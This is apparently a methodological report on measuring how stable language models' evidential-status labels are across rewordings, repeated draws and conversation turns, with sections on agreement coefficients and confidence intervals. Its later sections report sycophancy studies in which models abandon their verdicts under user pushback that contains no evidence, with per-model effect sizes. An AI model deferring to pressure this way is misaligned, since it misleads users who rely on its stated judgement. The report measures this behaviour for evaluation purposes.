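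In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models, using 30 prompts that differed in tone and phrasing, with one answer for each. To measure run-to-run variation, they also repeated one prompt ten times. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across prompts to the standard deviation across repeats, and compared the sum with how much the models differed. The sum was larger in 49 of 117 cases (42%).

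This design assumes that the noise on one prompt is typical of all 30. Each of GPT-4o's 30 answers was also a random draw, so the spread across prompts already includes the noise, and adding the spread across repeats counts it twice. For the open models, the repeats ran at temperature 1 and the 30 prompts at temperature 0, so subtracting one spread from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at deterministic settings and has a recorded noise of zero on every question, which Nguyen and Ahmad treat as a lower bound.

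*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the design closest to what a stability study needs. It allows several answers to each of several paraphrases, so the effect of wording can be separated from sampling noise. Its "prompt sensitivity ratio" is the share of the total variance that lies between paraphrases. The paper computes this ratio from embeddings because open-ended answers can be partly alike, a complication that three fixed labels avoid.

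The ratio needs enough answers per paraphrase. With three paraphrases and two answers each, an uncorrected calculation gives a ratio of about 40% even when wording has no effect, because averages of two answers differ a lot by chance. Comparing distinct pairs of answers removes this bias. In some experiments, Cox and colleagues use six paraphrases with one answer each. This design may be a good way to estimate a model's overall uncertainty, but it can't provide a noise floor.

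### Confidence intervals

Suppose an evaluator tests 200 claims with four pairs of wordings each and finds that the labels differ in 10% of the 800 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 800), or ±2.1 points. But pairs from the same claim tend to flip together, because the claim may be borderline and the pairs may share a wording. For *k* pairs per claim with a correlation of *ρ* between them, the variance is larger by a factor of

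1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*.

With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the 800 pairs give the same precision as 320 independent pairs and the margin grows to ±3.3 points.

The evaluator can resample whole claims to get the interval without estimating the correlation. Each resample picks 200 claims at random, with replacement, from the original 200 and keeps all of each claim's wordings and draws. The evaluator recomputes the excess flip rate for the new set, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The draws within a claim don't need resampling, because the differences between claims already include their noise. Resampling them could also pair a draw with a copy of itself, which would lower the noise floor again.

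The resulting interval applies to claims of the same kind as those in the set. An evaluator who cares only about these 200 claims, such as when they are the statements in one medical guideline, can ignore the uncertainty from choosing claims. Wang (2025) makes this distinction for benchmark scores in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using "data noise" for the choice of questions and "prediction noise" for the randomness of the answers.

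### Comparing two models

An evaluator comparing two models should give both the same claims in the same wordings, then subtract one model's result from the other's for each claim and resample the differences. Suppose each model's flip rate has a margin of ±3.3 points. If the models were tested on separate sets of claims, the margin for the difference between them would be about ±4.6 points. If they share the claims and their flip rates correlate at 0.6 across claims, it would be about ±2.9. A difference of four points would exceed the margin only in the second design.

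Wang works through a similar case for accuracy on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half the problems, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems. Either pairing the results by problem or averaging many answers per problem lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that after pairing, the randomness of the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions.

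Ayyagari found the opposite when a judge model ranked other models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, six of nine neighbouring pairs in one ranking were statistically indistinguishable, and six would still have been indistinguishable with a perfectly consistent judge. The uncertainty came mainly from the limited set of prompts. One likely reason for the difference is that Ayyagari's judges ran at temperature 0 on fixed answers, so averaging had little randomness to remove.

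### What zero flips can rule out

Suppose an evaluator draws 21 labels for one wording and all of them are "established". If the model gives some other label with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²¹, which falls to 5% when *p* is 13%. The evaluator can therefore rule out a *p* above 13% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out 10%. If *p* were 13%, the noise floor for this claim would be about 23%.

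The 21 draws form 210 pairs, all of which match, but these are not 210 independent tests. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of independent observations. A limit below 5% requires 59 agreeing draws, and a limit below 1% requires 299.

The same caution applies across claims. If 200 claims with four pairs each produce no flips, the safe sample size is 200 rather than 800, so the flip rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

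### Whether to buy claims, wordings or draws

Adding claims is usually the best way to make an average more precise. In the example with a margin of ±3.3 points, doubling the number of claims reduces the margin to ±2.3. Doubling the pairs per claim from four to eight takes about as much work but reduces it only to ±3.1.

The excess flip rate can be an exception because it is the difference between two noisy estimates. The table shows the margins for two ways of dividing 2,000 calls among claims with two wordings each.

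| How the model behaves | 500 claims, 2 draws per wording | 200 claims, 5 draws per wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every claim has an 80/20 split under both wordings | ±2.4 points | ±1.3 points |
| Repeated draws always agree, and rewording changes the label on 10% of claims | ±2.6 points | ±4.2 points |

In the first row, chance is the only source of error, and extra draws average it out. In the second row, extra draws add nothing because they always repeat the first draw. Real models will be somewhere in between. A pilot with about 50 claims and five draws per wording should show which row a model is closer to.

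More paraphrases are useful for testing whether any reasonable phrasing would change the label, since three can easily miss a phrasing that does. They also help if the existing paraphrases are all of one kind, such as synonym swaps.

Two draws per wording are enough for an average over hundreds of claims, but a verdict on an individual claim requires more. In Yagubyan's data, a single trial matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% required the majority of 11 trials. For the 15 least stable questions, even 50 trials were not enough.

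Yagubyan recommends screening all items with five to ten trials, then running 20 to 50 trials on the ambiguous ones. This saves money but can distort the noise floor. Suppose an evaluator takes two draws for each claim, stops if they agree, and otherwise continues to ten. Among claims whose labels split 80/20, 68% would stop with an estimated noise of zero, and the average estimate across all such claims would be about 13% instead of 32%. The evaluator can avoid this by computing the noise floor from the first two draws of every claim and using the later draws only to decide which claims are unstable.

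## Agreement coefficients and when they mislead

A model that answers "established" to almost everything will have a low flip rate even if its answers don't depend on the claims. Agreement coefficients are meant to correct for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce. Statisticians designed them for people sorting the same items, such as two radiologists reading the same scans. To apply one to a language model, the evaluator treats each wording as a rater and the claims as the items.

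### Wordings as raters

Treating paraphrases as raters is an imperfect analogy because a radiologist is the same person for every scan, but paraphrase 1 of one claim has nothing in common with paraphrase 1 of another. Any statistic that depends on the habits of "rater 1" is therefore meaningless when the evaluator rewords the claims. It makes sense when the evaluator rewords the instruction, because each reworded instruction applies to every claim.

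Repeated samples from one wording can also be treated as raters. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three small open models pick the best of five answers 100 times per question. They measured the consistency of the picks with McDonald's omega, a reliability coefficient from psychology. Omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at temperatures between 0.25 and 1, and was 1 at temperature 0, where every run gave the same output.

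### The formulas

Raw agreement, *A*, is the share of pairs of wordings whose labels match, which is 1 minus the pair-level flip rate over all pairs. Most coefficients have the form

(*A* − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ),

where *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything worse. The coefficients differ in how they define chance.

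In the table, *N* is the number of labels in the data, *N*ₖ is the number that are label *k*, *p*ₖ = *N*ₖ/*N*, and *K* is the number of labels on the scale. For Cohen's kappa, which compares only two wordings, *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the shares of label *k* under each.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement *A*ₑ | What counts as chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen's kappa | Σ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ | Each wording gets random labels, in that wording's own proportions |
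| Fleiss' kappa | Σ *p*ₖ² | All wordings get random labels in the same pooled proportions |
| Krippendorff's alpha (nominal) | Σ *N*ₖ(*N*ₖ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1) | The labels in the data are shuffled among the claims |
| Gwet's AC1 | Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) / (*K* − 1) | Only some labels are guesses, and guesses are rare when one label dominates |

Cohen's kappa can be higher when a model's label changes all go in one direction than when they go both ways. Suppose a model labels 100 claims under two versions of the instruction. It labels 40 claims "established" under both versions, 20 "contested" under both, and the other 40 differently. If those 40 changes split evenly between the two directions, Cohen's kappa is 0.17. If all 40 go from "established" to "contested", it is 0.29, because the two versions now have different proportions of each label, which lowers chance agreement. Fleiss' kappa is 0.17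 in both cases. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect decades ago, and *QADI as a New Method and Alternative to Kappa for Accuracy Assessment*, on checking maps made from satellite images, lists it among the reasons for abandoning kappa.

Alpha is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa, except that it never pairs a label with itself, which matters in small data sets. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, writes it in terms of disagreement:

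α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between labels of the same claim, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two labels in the data. In the nominal version, any two different labels count as a disagreement of 1. In the distance-weighted versions, the disagreement is larger the further apart the two labels are on the scale.

An evaluator can also compute alpha when labels are missing, such as when the model refused some wordings. But the calculation then leaves out the refusals, along with any claim that has only one label left. Counting "refused" as an extra label avoids this in the nominal version. In the distance-weighted versions, though, "refused" has no natural distance from the other labels.

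For AC1, the statistician Kilem Gwet assumes that raters recognise the right label for most items and guess only on the hard ones. The formula estimates the share of guesses from how evenly the labels are spread. The estimate is 100% if all labels are equally common and zero if the data contain only one label. Two guesses match with probability 1/*K*, and multiplying this by the estimated share of guesses gives *A*ₑ. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, *A*ₑ can never exceed 0.5. With three labels, the limit is one third.

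### Alpha for the ten-claim example

Of the varying model's 40 labels, 18 are "established", 16 are "contested" and 6 are "speculative". The two labels differ in half of the pairs of wordings of the same claim, so *D*ₒ is 0.50.

*D*ₑ is the share of pairs that differ when every label is paired with every other label, whatever the claim. Of the 780 pairs, 18 × 16 = 288 combine "established" with "contested", 18 × 6 = 108 combine "established" with "speculative", and 16 × 6 = 96 combine "contested" with "speculative". So 492 pairs differ, *D*ₑ is 492/780 = 0.631, and alpha is 1 − 0.50/0.631 = 0.21. This means two labels for the same claim differ only about a fifth less often than two labels picked at random.

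The fixed model never changes its label for a claim, so *D*ₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. It labels three claims wrongly, but this doesn't lower alpha because agreement coefficients don't use the reference labels.

For the constant model, both *D*ₒ and *D*ₑ are 0, because every label in the data is "contested". Alpha and Fleiss' kappa are then both 0/0, which is undefined, but AC1 is 1, because its estimate of the share of guesses is zero. The evaluator can at least tell from an undefined coefficient that something is wrong.

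### The skew problem

The coefficients diverge most when one label is much more common than the others. Two hypothetical sets of 100 claims, with each claim worded two ways, illustrate this. In the skewed set, 96 claims get "established" under both wordings, two change from "established" to "contested", and two change the other way. In the balanced set, 48 claims get "established" under both wordings, 48 get "contested" under both, and four change labels, again two in each direction. Raw agreement is 96% in both sets.

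| | Skewed set | Balanced set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.02 | 0.92 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (nominal) | −0.02 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| "Established" answers repeated under the other wording | 192 of 196 | 96 of 100 |
| "Contested" answers repeated under the other wording | 0 of 4 | 96 of 100 |

In the skewed set, each wording gets "established" 98 times out of 100. Random labels in these proportions would match 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08% of the time, slightly more often than the model's labels do, so kappa is just below zero. In the balanced set, random labels would match only 50% of the time, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.92.

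The AC1 values in the table assume a three-label scale, although the model never used "speculative". On a two-label scale, AC1 for the balanced set would be 0.92. So an evaluator can raise AC1 by adding a label the model never uses.

Kappa for the skewed set depends on very few claims. If one of the 96 had been labeled "contested" under both wordings, kappa would be 0.31 instead of −0.02, and raw agreement would still be 96%.

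The last two rows of the table are the easiest to interpret. In the skewed set, "established" is a stable label, but the model never gave "contested" twice for the same claim. Four answers are too few to show how the model treats contested claims in general, and no coefficient can correct for so small a sample.

Real data are often less extreme. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), human annotators said "yes" to a question about completeness only 11.8% of the time. Kappa for these answers was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. These values imply that two annotators agreed about 88% of the time, and that when one said "yes", another did so about 48% of the time, four times the 11.8% expected by chance. Neither coefficient alone shows that the annotators could clearly tell some answers apart but often disagreed on which ones deserved a "yes".

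### A near-zero kappa in an ultrasound study

The same problem appears when researchers run one prompt several times. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, had the two models turn 215 free-text ultrasound reports into structured ones, three times each. Radiologists graded the results on a three-point scale. All three runs got the same grade for 84.2% of reports with GPT-4 and 81.4% with DeepSeek-R1, yet weighted Fleiss' kappa was −0.005 for GPT-4 and 0.138 for DeepSeek-R1.

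Zhang and colleagues attribute the low values to skew, because the vast majority of outputs got the top grade. They conclude that the raw agreement rates are more meaningful for clinicians. They also report that at least two runs agreed on more than 90% of reports. This criterion is easy to meet, because a report fails it only if the three runs assign all three grades.

Their explanation is correct but incomplete, because the low coefficients also reflect whether a model falls short on the same reports each time. Suppose each GPT-4 run missed the top grade on a random 5.6% of the reports. All three runs would then get the top grade on 84% of the reports, as observed, and about two reports would miss it in at least two of the three runs, compared with the one that did. For DeepSeek-R1, the same calculation predicts about three such reports, but there were seven. GPT-4's failures therefore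 look random, while DeepSeek-R1 seems to have fallen short repeatedly on a few particular reports. The numbers are small, but they fit GPT-4's kappa of about zero and DeepSeek-R1's kappa of slightly above zero.

Running the model three times and taking the majority result, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes most random failures but not repeated ones. The complete-agreement rates of 84.2% and 81.4% do not distinguish between the two.

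### Is kappa unfair to skewed labels?

Researchers have argued for decades about when agreement coefficients mislead, and *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that complaints about kappa and alpha have increased since 2013.

According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, Gwet objects that kappa computes chance agreement from all the labels, including those that weren't guesses. If 98 of 100 claims are established, a good model will label about 98 of them "established" under every wording, and it seems wrong to treat nearly all of that agreement as luck. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) reports a practical problem with kappa. It compares GPT-4o's judgements of search results with people's, separately for many groups of similar items. Kappa fell towards zero in groups where one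 label dominated, whatever the raw agreement, while AC1 still varied between those groups, so the study uses AC1 as its main measure.

Krippendorff takes the opposite view. When raters can't distinguish between items, alpha is zero and their labels can't be trusted to represent anything about the items. On this view, a model that gives nearly every claim the same label shows little ability to tell claims apart, however often it repeats that label.

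A simple example supports Krippendorff's concern. Suppose a program never reads the claim and answers at random, "established" 98% of the time and "contested" otherwise. Two of its answers would match 96% of the time, and its AC1 would be about 0.96, the same as for the skewed set. So a high AC1 can't rule out that the model is ignoring the claims. Kappa for this program would be about zero, which is appropriate because its answers match only by chance.

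*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) summarises a 2023 analysis by Vach and Gerke, who stress that AC1 and kappa estimate different quantities because they model chance differently. AC1 is therefore an alternative to kappa, not a correction of it. At a fixed level of raw agreement on a two-label scale, AC1 rises and kappa falls as the labels become more skewed.

Much of this dispute is avoidable for evidential-status labels because an evaluator can choose the claims, whereas a hospital can't choose how many of its patients have a rare disease. If the reference labels are split roughly evenly and the model still answers "established" 98% of the time, the skew comes from the model, and a kappa near zero is a useful warning. If 98% of the reference labels are "established", a kappa near zero mostly shows that the set can't test whether the model distinguishes between labels. The remedy is to add contested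 and speculative claims rather than switch coefficients.

When the claims are fixed in advance, for example because they all come from one guideline, reporting several measures together is safest. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, pairwise kappa and raw agreement for models that judge the safety of text.

### Ordered labels need weights

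Nominal coefficients treat every change of label as equally serious. This loses a lot of information when most changes are between neighbouring labels.

In *Global Automation Atlas*, for example, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rate work tasks on a four-level scale, from 0 (no credible way to automate the task) to 3 (technology could take over a large share of it). To check stability, they reworded the system prompt in three ways and applied each version to 1,000 tasks. With each version, 96% to 98% of the new ratings were within one level of the original, and most of the disagreements were between adjacent levels. When GPT-5.4 mini rated 18,169 tasks with the original prompt, it matched Gemini's exact level only 48.1% of the time but was within one level 95.0% of the time.

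The 48.1% figure makes the two models look further apart than they are, but the 95.0% figure overstates their agreement. Two raters picking at random from four levels would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. With three levels, this would rise to 78%. GPT-5.4 mini also favoured the middle of the scale, which makes agreement within one level more likely because a rating of 1 or 2 is within one level of three of the four possible ratings.

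A distance-weighted coefficient accounts for both distance and chance. In the ten-claim example, the labels are scored 0, 1 and 2 as before, and each disagreement is weighted by the squared difference between its scores. All of the varying model's flips are between neighbouring labels, so *D*ₒ is still 0.50. But the 108 random pairs of "established" and "speculative" now have a weight of 4 each, so *D*ₑ rises to (288 + 96 + 4 × 108) / 780 = 1.046. Alpha is 1 − 0.50/1.046 = 0.52, compared with 0.21 without weights.

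If the varying model's odd label is instead "speculative" on claims 1 to 5 and "established" on claims 9 and 10, with claims 6 to 8 as before, half of the pairs still differ and nominal alpha barely changes, from 0.21 to 0.22. The squared-distance version falls from 0.52 to −0.04, because most flips now go from one end of the scale to the other.

Weights depend on the evaluator's judgement, though. Squared differences assume that "contested" lies exactly halfway between "speculative" and "established". Krippendorff also gives an ordinal version, in which the distance between two labels depends on how often raters used them and any labels between them. The ordinal version gives 0.45 in the ten-claim example. Both methods rely on the conventional order of the three labels, so an evaluator who doubts that order should also report the nominal version.

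A poorly chosen label order can distort a weighted agreement coefficient. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human reviewers on questions about bias in clinical trials, coding "yes" as 5, "probably yes" as 4, "probably no" as 3, "no" as 2 and "no information" as 1. With squared weights on these codes, a disagreement between "yes" and "no information" would count 16 times as much as one between "no" and "no information", although a lack of information is no closer to "no" than to "yes". Placing refusals at the bottom of the evidential scale would cause the same problem.

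Small changes in level can also have large consequences. Garg and colleagues count a task as "exposed" to automation if its level is 2 or 3. On that two-way split, the reworded prompts gave the same result as the original on only 84% to 89% of tasks, because a move between levels 1 and 2 changes whether a task counts as exposed. Similarly, if readers act only on claims marked "established", a flip between "established" and "contested" matters more to them than one between "contested" and "speculative". A coefficient that weights the two flips equally would hide this difference.

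### Why verbal grades don't transfer

Researchers often translate coefficients into words using bands that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa. A value up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. Applied to the varying model, they give four different verdicts on the same 40 labels:

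| Coefficient | Value | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.19 | Slight |
| Alpha, nominal | 0.21 | Fair |
| AC1 | 0.28 | Fair |
| Alpha, squared distance | 0.52 | Moderate |
| AC2 (AC1 with squared-distance weights) | 0.68 | Substantial |

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the Landis and Koch bands are inappropriate for AC1, but researchers still use them this way. Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, measured how far experts agreed when rating chatbot answers about bone injuries. They used AC2 with squared-distance weights and the same bands, and described overall agreement as "substantial". That description would also apply to the varying model, which changes its label on every claim.

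### Uncertainty and sampling noise

Agreement coefficients should be reported with confidence intervals, just as flip rates should. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the usual variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, which SPSS and an R package had adopted, isn't valid for confidence intervals. Resampling whole claims works for any of the coefficients, but it can fail when the labels are very skewed. In the skewed set above, about 1.7% of resamples would contain only claims labelled "established" both times, leaving kappa undefined. The evaluator should report how often this happens instead of silently dropping those resamples.

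With one draw per wording, a coefficient mixes the effect of wording with sampling noise. An evaluator who has repeated draws should also compute alpha between draws of the same wording, using the same *D*ₑ as for alpha between wordings. Suppose labels differ in 12% of pairs between wordings and 8% of pairs within a wording, and *D*ₑ is 0.60. Alpha is then 0.80 between wordings and 0.87 within a wording. The difference is the excess flip rate divided by *D*ₑ (0.04/0.60, or about 0.07), so most of the between-wording alpha's shortfall from 1 is due to noise.

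### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| How often will a reader see a different label after a rewording? | Pair-level flip rate, alongside the noise floor |
| Do the labels depend on the claims, or could the model be answering at random? | Nominal alpha, on a set with a balanced mix of reference labels |
| Are the label changes small or large? | Distance-weighted alpha, if the order of the labels is defensible |
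| Do two versions of the instruction agree, allowing for each one's own tendency? | Cohen's kappa, with the table of label changes to reveal any drift |
| Is a rare label stable? | The share of its uses that the model repeats under another wording |
| How does the result compare with a study that reports AC1? | AC1 with the same number of labels, next to alpha and raw agreement |

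## Measuring stability across turns of a conversation

Users often ask for a label again later in a conversation, after they have talked about something else, disagreed with the first answer or pasted in a new study. If the label changes, the evaluator has to decide whether the change is a fault and whether the model would have made it even without the intervening turns.

### Four kinds of later turn

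Only new evidence can justify a new label. The other three kinds of turn leave the evidence as it was.

| What happens before the model gives the label again | Example | Can it justify a new label? | What to compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral repeat | The user asks for the label again | No | The same question in a fresh conversation |
| Unrelated talk | The user asks for a pasta recipe, then for the label | No | A neutral repeat |
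| Pushback | The user says the label is wrong, then asks for it again | No | A neutral repeat |
| New evidence | The user pastes in a trial report, then asks for the label | Yes | The same conversation with an irrelevant report of similar length |

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) draws the same distinction, between "pressure" and "evidence" messages.

Neutrally repeating a question seems to change a model's answers little. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) had open-weight models answer short factual questions and then varied the user's next message. Asking again, or telling the model it was right, almost never led it to correct a wrong answer. Naming the correct answer often did, whether or not the user also said the model was wrong. Of the 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B kept after one repeat of the question, further repeats up to the fifth turn corrected two,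 while naming the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. The repeat message wasn't perfectly neutral, since it included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong.

Tran also found that a bare "I think that's wrong" unsettled correct answers without steering the model towards any particular alternative. An evaluator should therefore test pushback that names another label ("I think this is contested") separately from pushback that names none. Most benchmarks don't do this, because each one fixes the number of turns, the content of the pushback and whether the user names an answer, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

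There is less evidence on unrelated talk. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined questions that came up more than once across 100 conversations with Llama-3.1-Instruct. Some got different kinds of answer in different conversations, generally more often when the conversations stayed on one topic. Related talk may therefore affect answers more than unrelated talk, and an evaluator who has the model label many claims in one long conversation may accidentally measure this influence.

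*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) has a good design for separating such drift from sampling noise. The researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, then followed it with four neutral requests to elaborate. They also asked it in five separate fresh conversations. Drift is the variation across turns that exceeds the variation between fresh conversations. The multi-turn part covered only 15 questions per model, so the design is more useful than the results.

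Pushback is harder to write for evidential status than for trivia because it must not contain evidence. "Most experts disagree with you" breaks this rule, since expert agreement is part of what the label describes. One scripted challenge in the Wiggle Framework, the set of tests in *Jagged Judges*, is a false claim that three independent reviewers disagree with the model's verdict. This claim changed 27% of verdicts at the first attempt, while mild doubt, a counterargument and an appeal to expert authority each changed 7% to 14%.

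*Resist and Update* (2026) separates pressure from evidence by stating how reliable the user is. The same disagreement counts as evidence if the user is reliable and as pressure if the user's reports are random, and the correct probability of each answer can be calculated exactly. For evidential-status labels, a simpler method is to use pushback that doesn't mention experts, studies or the user's credentials.

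### Three measures over turns

With the wording and the draw fixed, let *L*(*i*, *t*) be the label for claim *i* at turn *t* of a conversation with *T* turns. As before, *d* is 1 if two labels differ and 0 if they match.

- The *flip rate after one turn* is the share of claims whose label at turn 2 differs from the label at turn 1: Σ *d*(*L*(*i*, 2), *L*(*i*, 1)) / *n*.
- The *turn of first flip* is the smallest *t* for which *L*(*i*, *t*) differs from *L*(*i*, 1).
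- The *number of flips* is how often the label changes from one turn to the next: Σ *d*(*L*(*i*, *t*), *L*(*i*, *t* − 1)), summed over turns 2 to *T*.

The last two measures come from SYCON Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 17 models. In the debate part, the researchers assigned the model a position, and the user disagreed four times in identical words without giving an argument. GPT-4o judged whether each reply still supported the position. The average "Turn of Flip" ranged from 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B to 4.97 for o3-mini, and the average "Number of Flip" from 2.63 to 0.01. Turn of Flip can be below 1 because it seems to count how many turns the model held its position, so giving way in the first reply scores 0.

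Testing label stability requires two changes to this scheme. First, the test should compare each reply with the model's own first label, whereas Hong and colleagues compare it with the position they assigned. Second, the judge should record which label the model gives at each turn. Their judge records only whether the model still holds the position, so it would miss a move from "contested" to "speculative" on a claim the model first called "established".

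Three conversations show how the measures differ:

| Labels at turns 1 to 5 | Flip after one turn? | Turn of first flip | Number of flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E, E, C, C, C | No | 3 | 1 |
| E, C, E, C, E | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| E, E, E, E, E | No | None | 0 |

Comparing only the first and last labels would make the second conversation look as stable as the third.

The average turn at which a label first flips can mislead because the evaluator must assign a number to conversations without a flip. Suppose that number is 6 in a five-turn test. A model that flips on half of the claims at turn 2 and never on the rest averages 4, and so does a model that flips on every claim at turn 4. It is better to plot the share of claims that have kept their first label up to each turn. For the first model, this share falls to 50% at turn 2 and stays there, while for the second it stays at 100% through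 turn 3 and drops to zero at turn 4.

In the ten-turn conversations in *Jagged Judges*, the pattern of changes across turns depended on the type of challenge. Repeating one mild challenge had almost no further effect after the second turn. But when another language model played the user and adapted its arguments to the replies, the share of changed verdicts rose from about 20% at the first challenge to about 50% at the tenth. The timing also depended on the answer scale. Under mild doubt, 14% of two-way verdicts had changed after one turn and 27% after ten. On a five-point scale, where usually only moves of two or more points counted as changes, the figures were 0.5% and 12%. The researchers had picked borderline items. On an unselected sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by the scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

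An adaptive persuader is a severe test of stability but a poor measure of it, because each model faces different messages and a capable persuader may make good arguments that a model could be right to accept.

### The matched control

Some labels would change even without the pushback. The evaluator finds out how many by replaying the same conversation with only the pushback removed, as a matched control.

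*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) builds its test, SycoLens, around this comparison. It reports about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each replay contains a question, an answer (usually the model's own earlier answer, copied exactly) and a follow-up from the user. The follow-up consists of one line of pushback and a request to settle the matter and state a final answer. The control omits the pushback but keeps the request.

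Let *r*(*i*, line) be the share of replays of item *i* in which the model abandons its earlier answer after a given line, and *r*(*i*, control) the same share without the line. The effect of the line is the average difference over *N* items:

Δ = Σ (*r*(*i*, line) − *r*(*i*, control)) / *N*.

The noise floor that the evaluator has already measured in fresh conversations is not suitable to subtract here, because it describes a model that can't see its earlier answer. Huang and Zhang use such a model as a baseline. Its second answer is another draw, so its label changes at exactly the rate of the noise floor, which is 32% for the 80/20 split used earlier.

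Models tend to keep an answer that is already in the transcript. Huang and Zhang tested this without any pushback, by inserting answers that the model itself gave only in a minority of draws. A model that ignored the inserted answers would have abandoned them 79% of the time. Nine models abandoned them about 42% of the time when the transcript contained only the verdict, and about 31% when it also contained a rationale of the model's usual length.

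Subtracting the noise floor can therefore hide a large effect. Suppose labels differ 32% of the time between fresh conversations, but the model changes its label in 8% of neutral repeats and in 30% of conversations with pushback. Subtracting the matched control's 8% from the 30% gives an effect of 22 points, while subtracting the 32% noise floor gives −2.

The results also depend on which first answer is replayed. When that answer was one the model gave in only a minority of draws, most models returned to their usual answer under pressure, almost regardless of the content of the user's message. Such flips mostly reflect the model's tendency toward its usual answer rather than deference to the user. An evaluator should therefore start from several sampled first answers per claim and keep the full text of each, including any reasoning.

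In a longer conversation, the control has a neutral repeat wherever the original has pushback. From the third turn on, the two conversations contain different replies from the model, so the difference between their labels reflects the whole sequence and not just the latest message. Replaying a fixed transcript with one new message avoids this problem, but it can't measure the cumulative effect of pushback.

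### Opinions, challenges and close calls

The main results of SycoLens come from 240 short moral stories, which the models judged "wrong" or "acceptable". Huang and Zhang don't treat either verdict as correct, so the results measure changes in the models' verdicts rather than errors. Some of the follow-up lines state an opposing opinion, such as "I'm certain this was wrong." Others challenge the answer without offering an alternative, such as "Are you sure?"

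A model's rank under opinion lines is almost unrelated to its rank under challenges. The average correlation between rankings was 0.82 for two different opinion lines, 0.88 for two different challenges, and −0.01 for an opinion line and a challenge. The table gives the effects of a fairly confident opinion and of the challenge "I don't think your answer is right", in percentage points above the control.

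| Model | Opposing opinion | Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The least stable of these four models would be GPT-5 mini in a benchmark that used only the opinion and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one that used only the challenge. The opinion had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra changed only 2 of its first-draw answers in 24,000 replays.

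Effects were much larger on stories near a model's boundary. To identify these stories, Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers per story from each model before applying any pressure, and counted a story as near the boundary if at least four answers were on the minority side. The opinion moved answers on these stories 39.7 points more than on unanimous stories, where all 21 answers agreed, and the challenge moved them 36.5 points more. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of the opinion was 91.7 points on its ten stories near the boundary and 17.5 points on its unanimous stories.

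Unanimous stories were so numerous that they still contributed about half of the total effect for the three models that the opinion affected most. Borderline claims therefore need separate figures here too, and the evaluator can identify them from the repeated draws already collected for the noise floor.

The answer format also changed the results. In the main test, the models replied freely and ended with a fixed line stating the verdict. Huang and Zhang also tried yes-or-no questions and a choice between lettered options. The rankings under opinions were similar across formats (correlations of 0.78 to 0.93), but those under challenges were less similar (0.30 to 0.63). With yes-or-no questions, pressure also tended to make models answer "no" more often, however the question was phrased. This would badly distort a label test, because a model would seem to lose confidence in a claim when asked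 "Is this claim established?" and to gain confidence when asked "Is this claim contested?" Asking for one of the three labels on a fixed last line avoids the problem.

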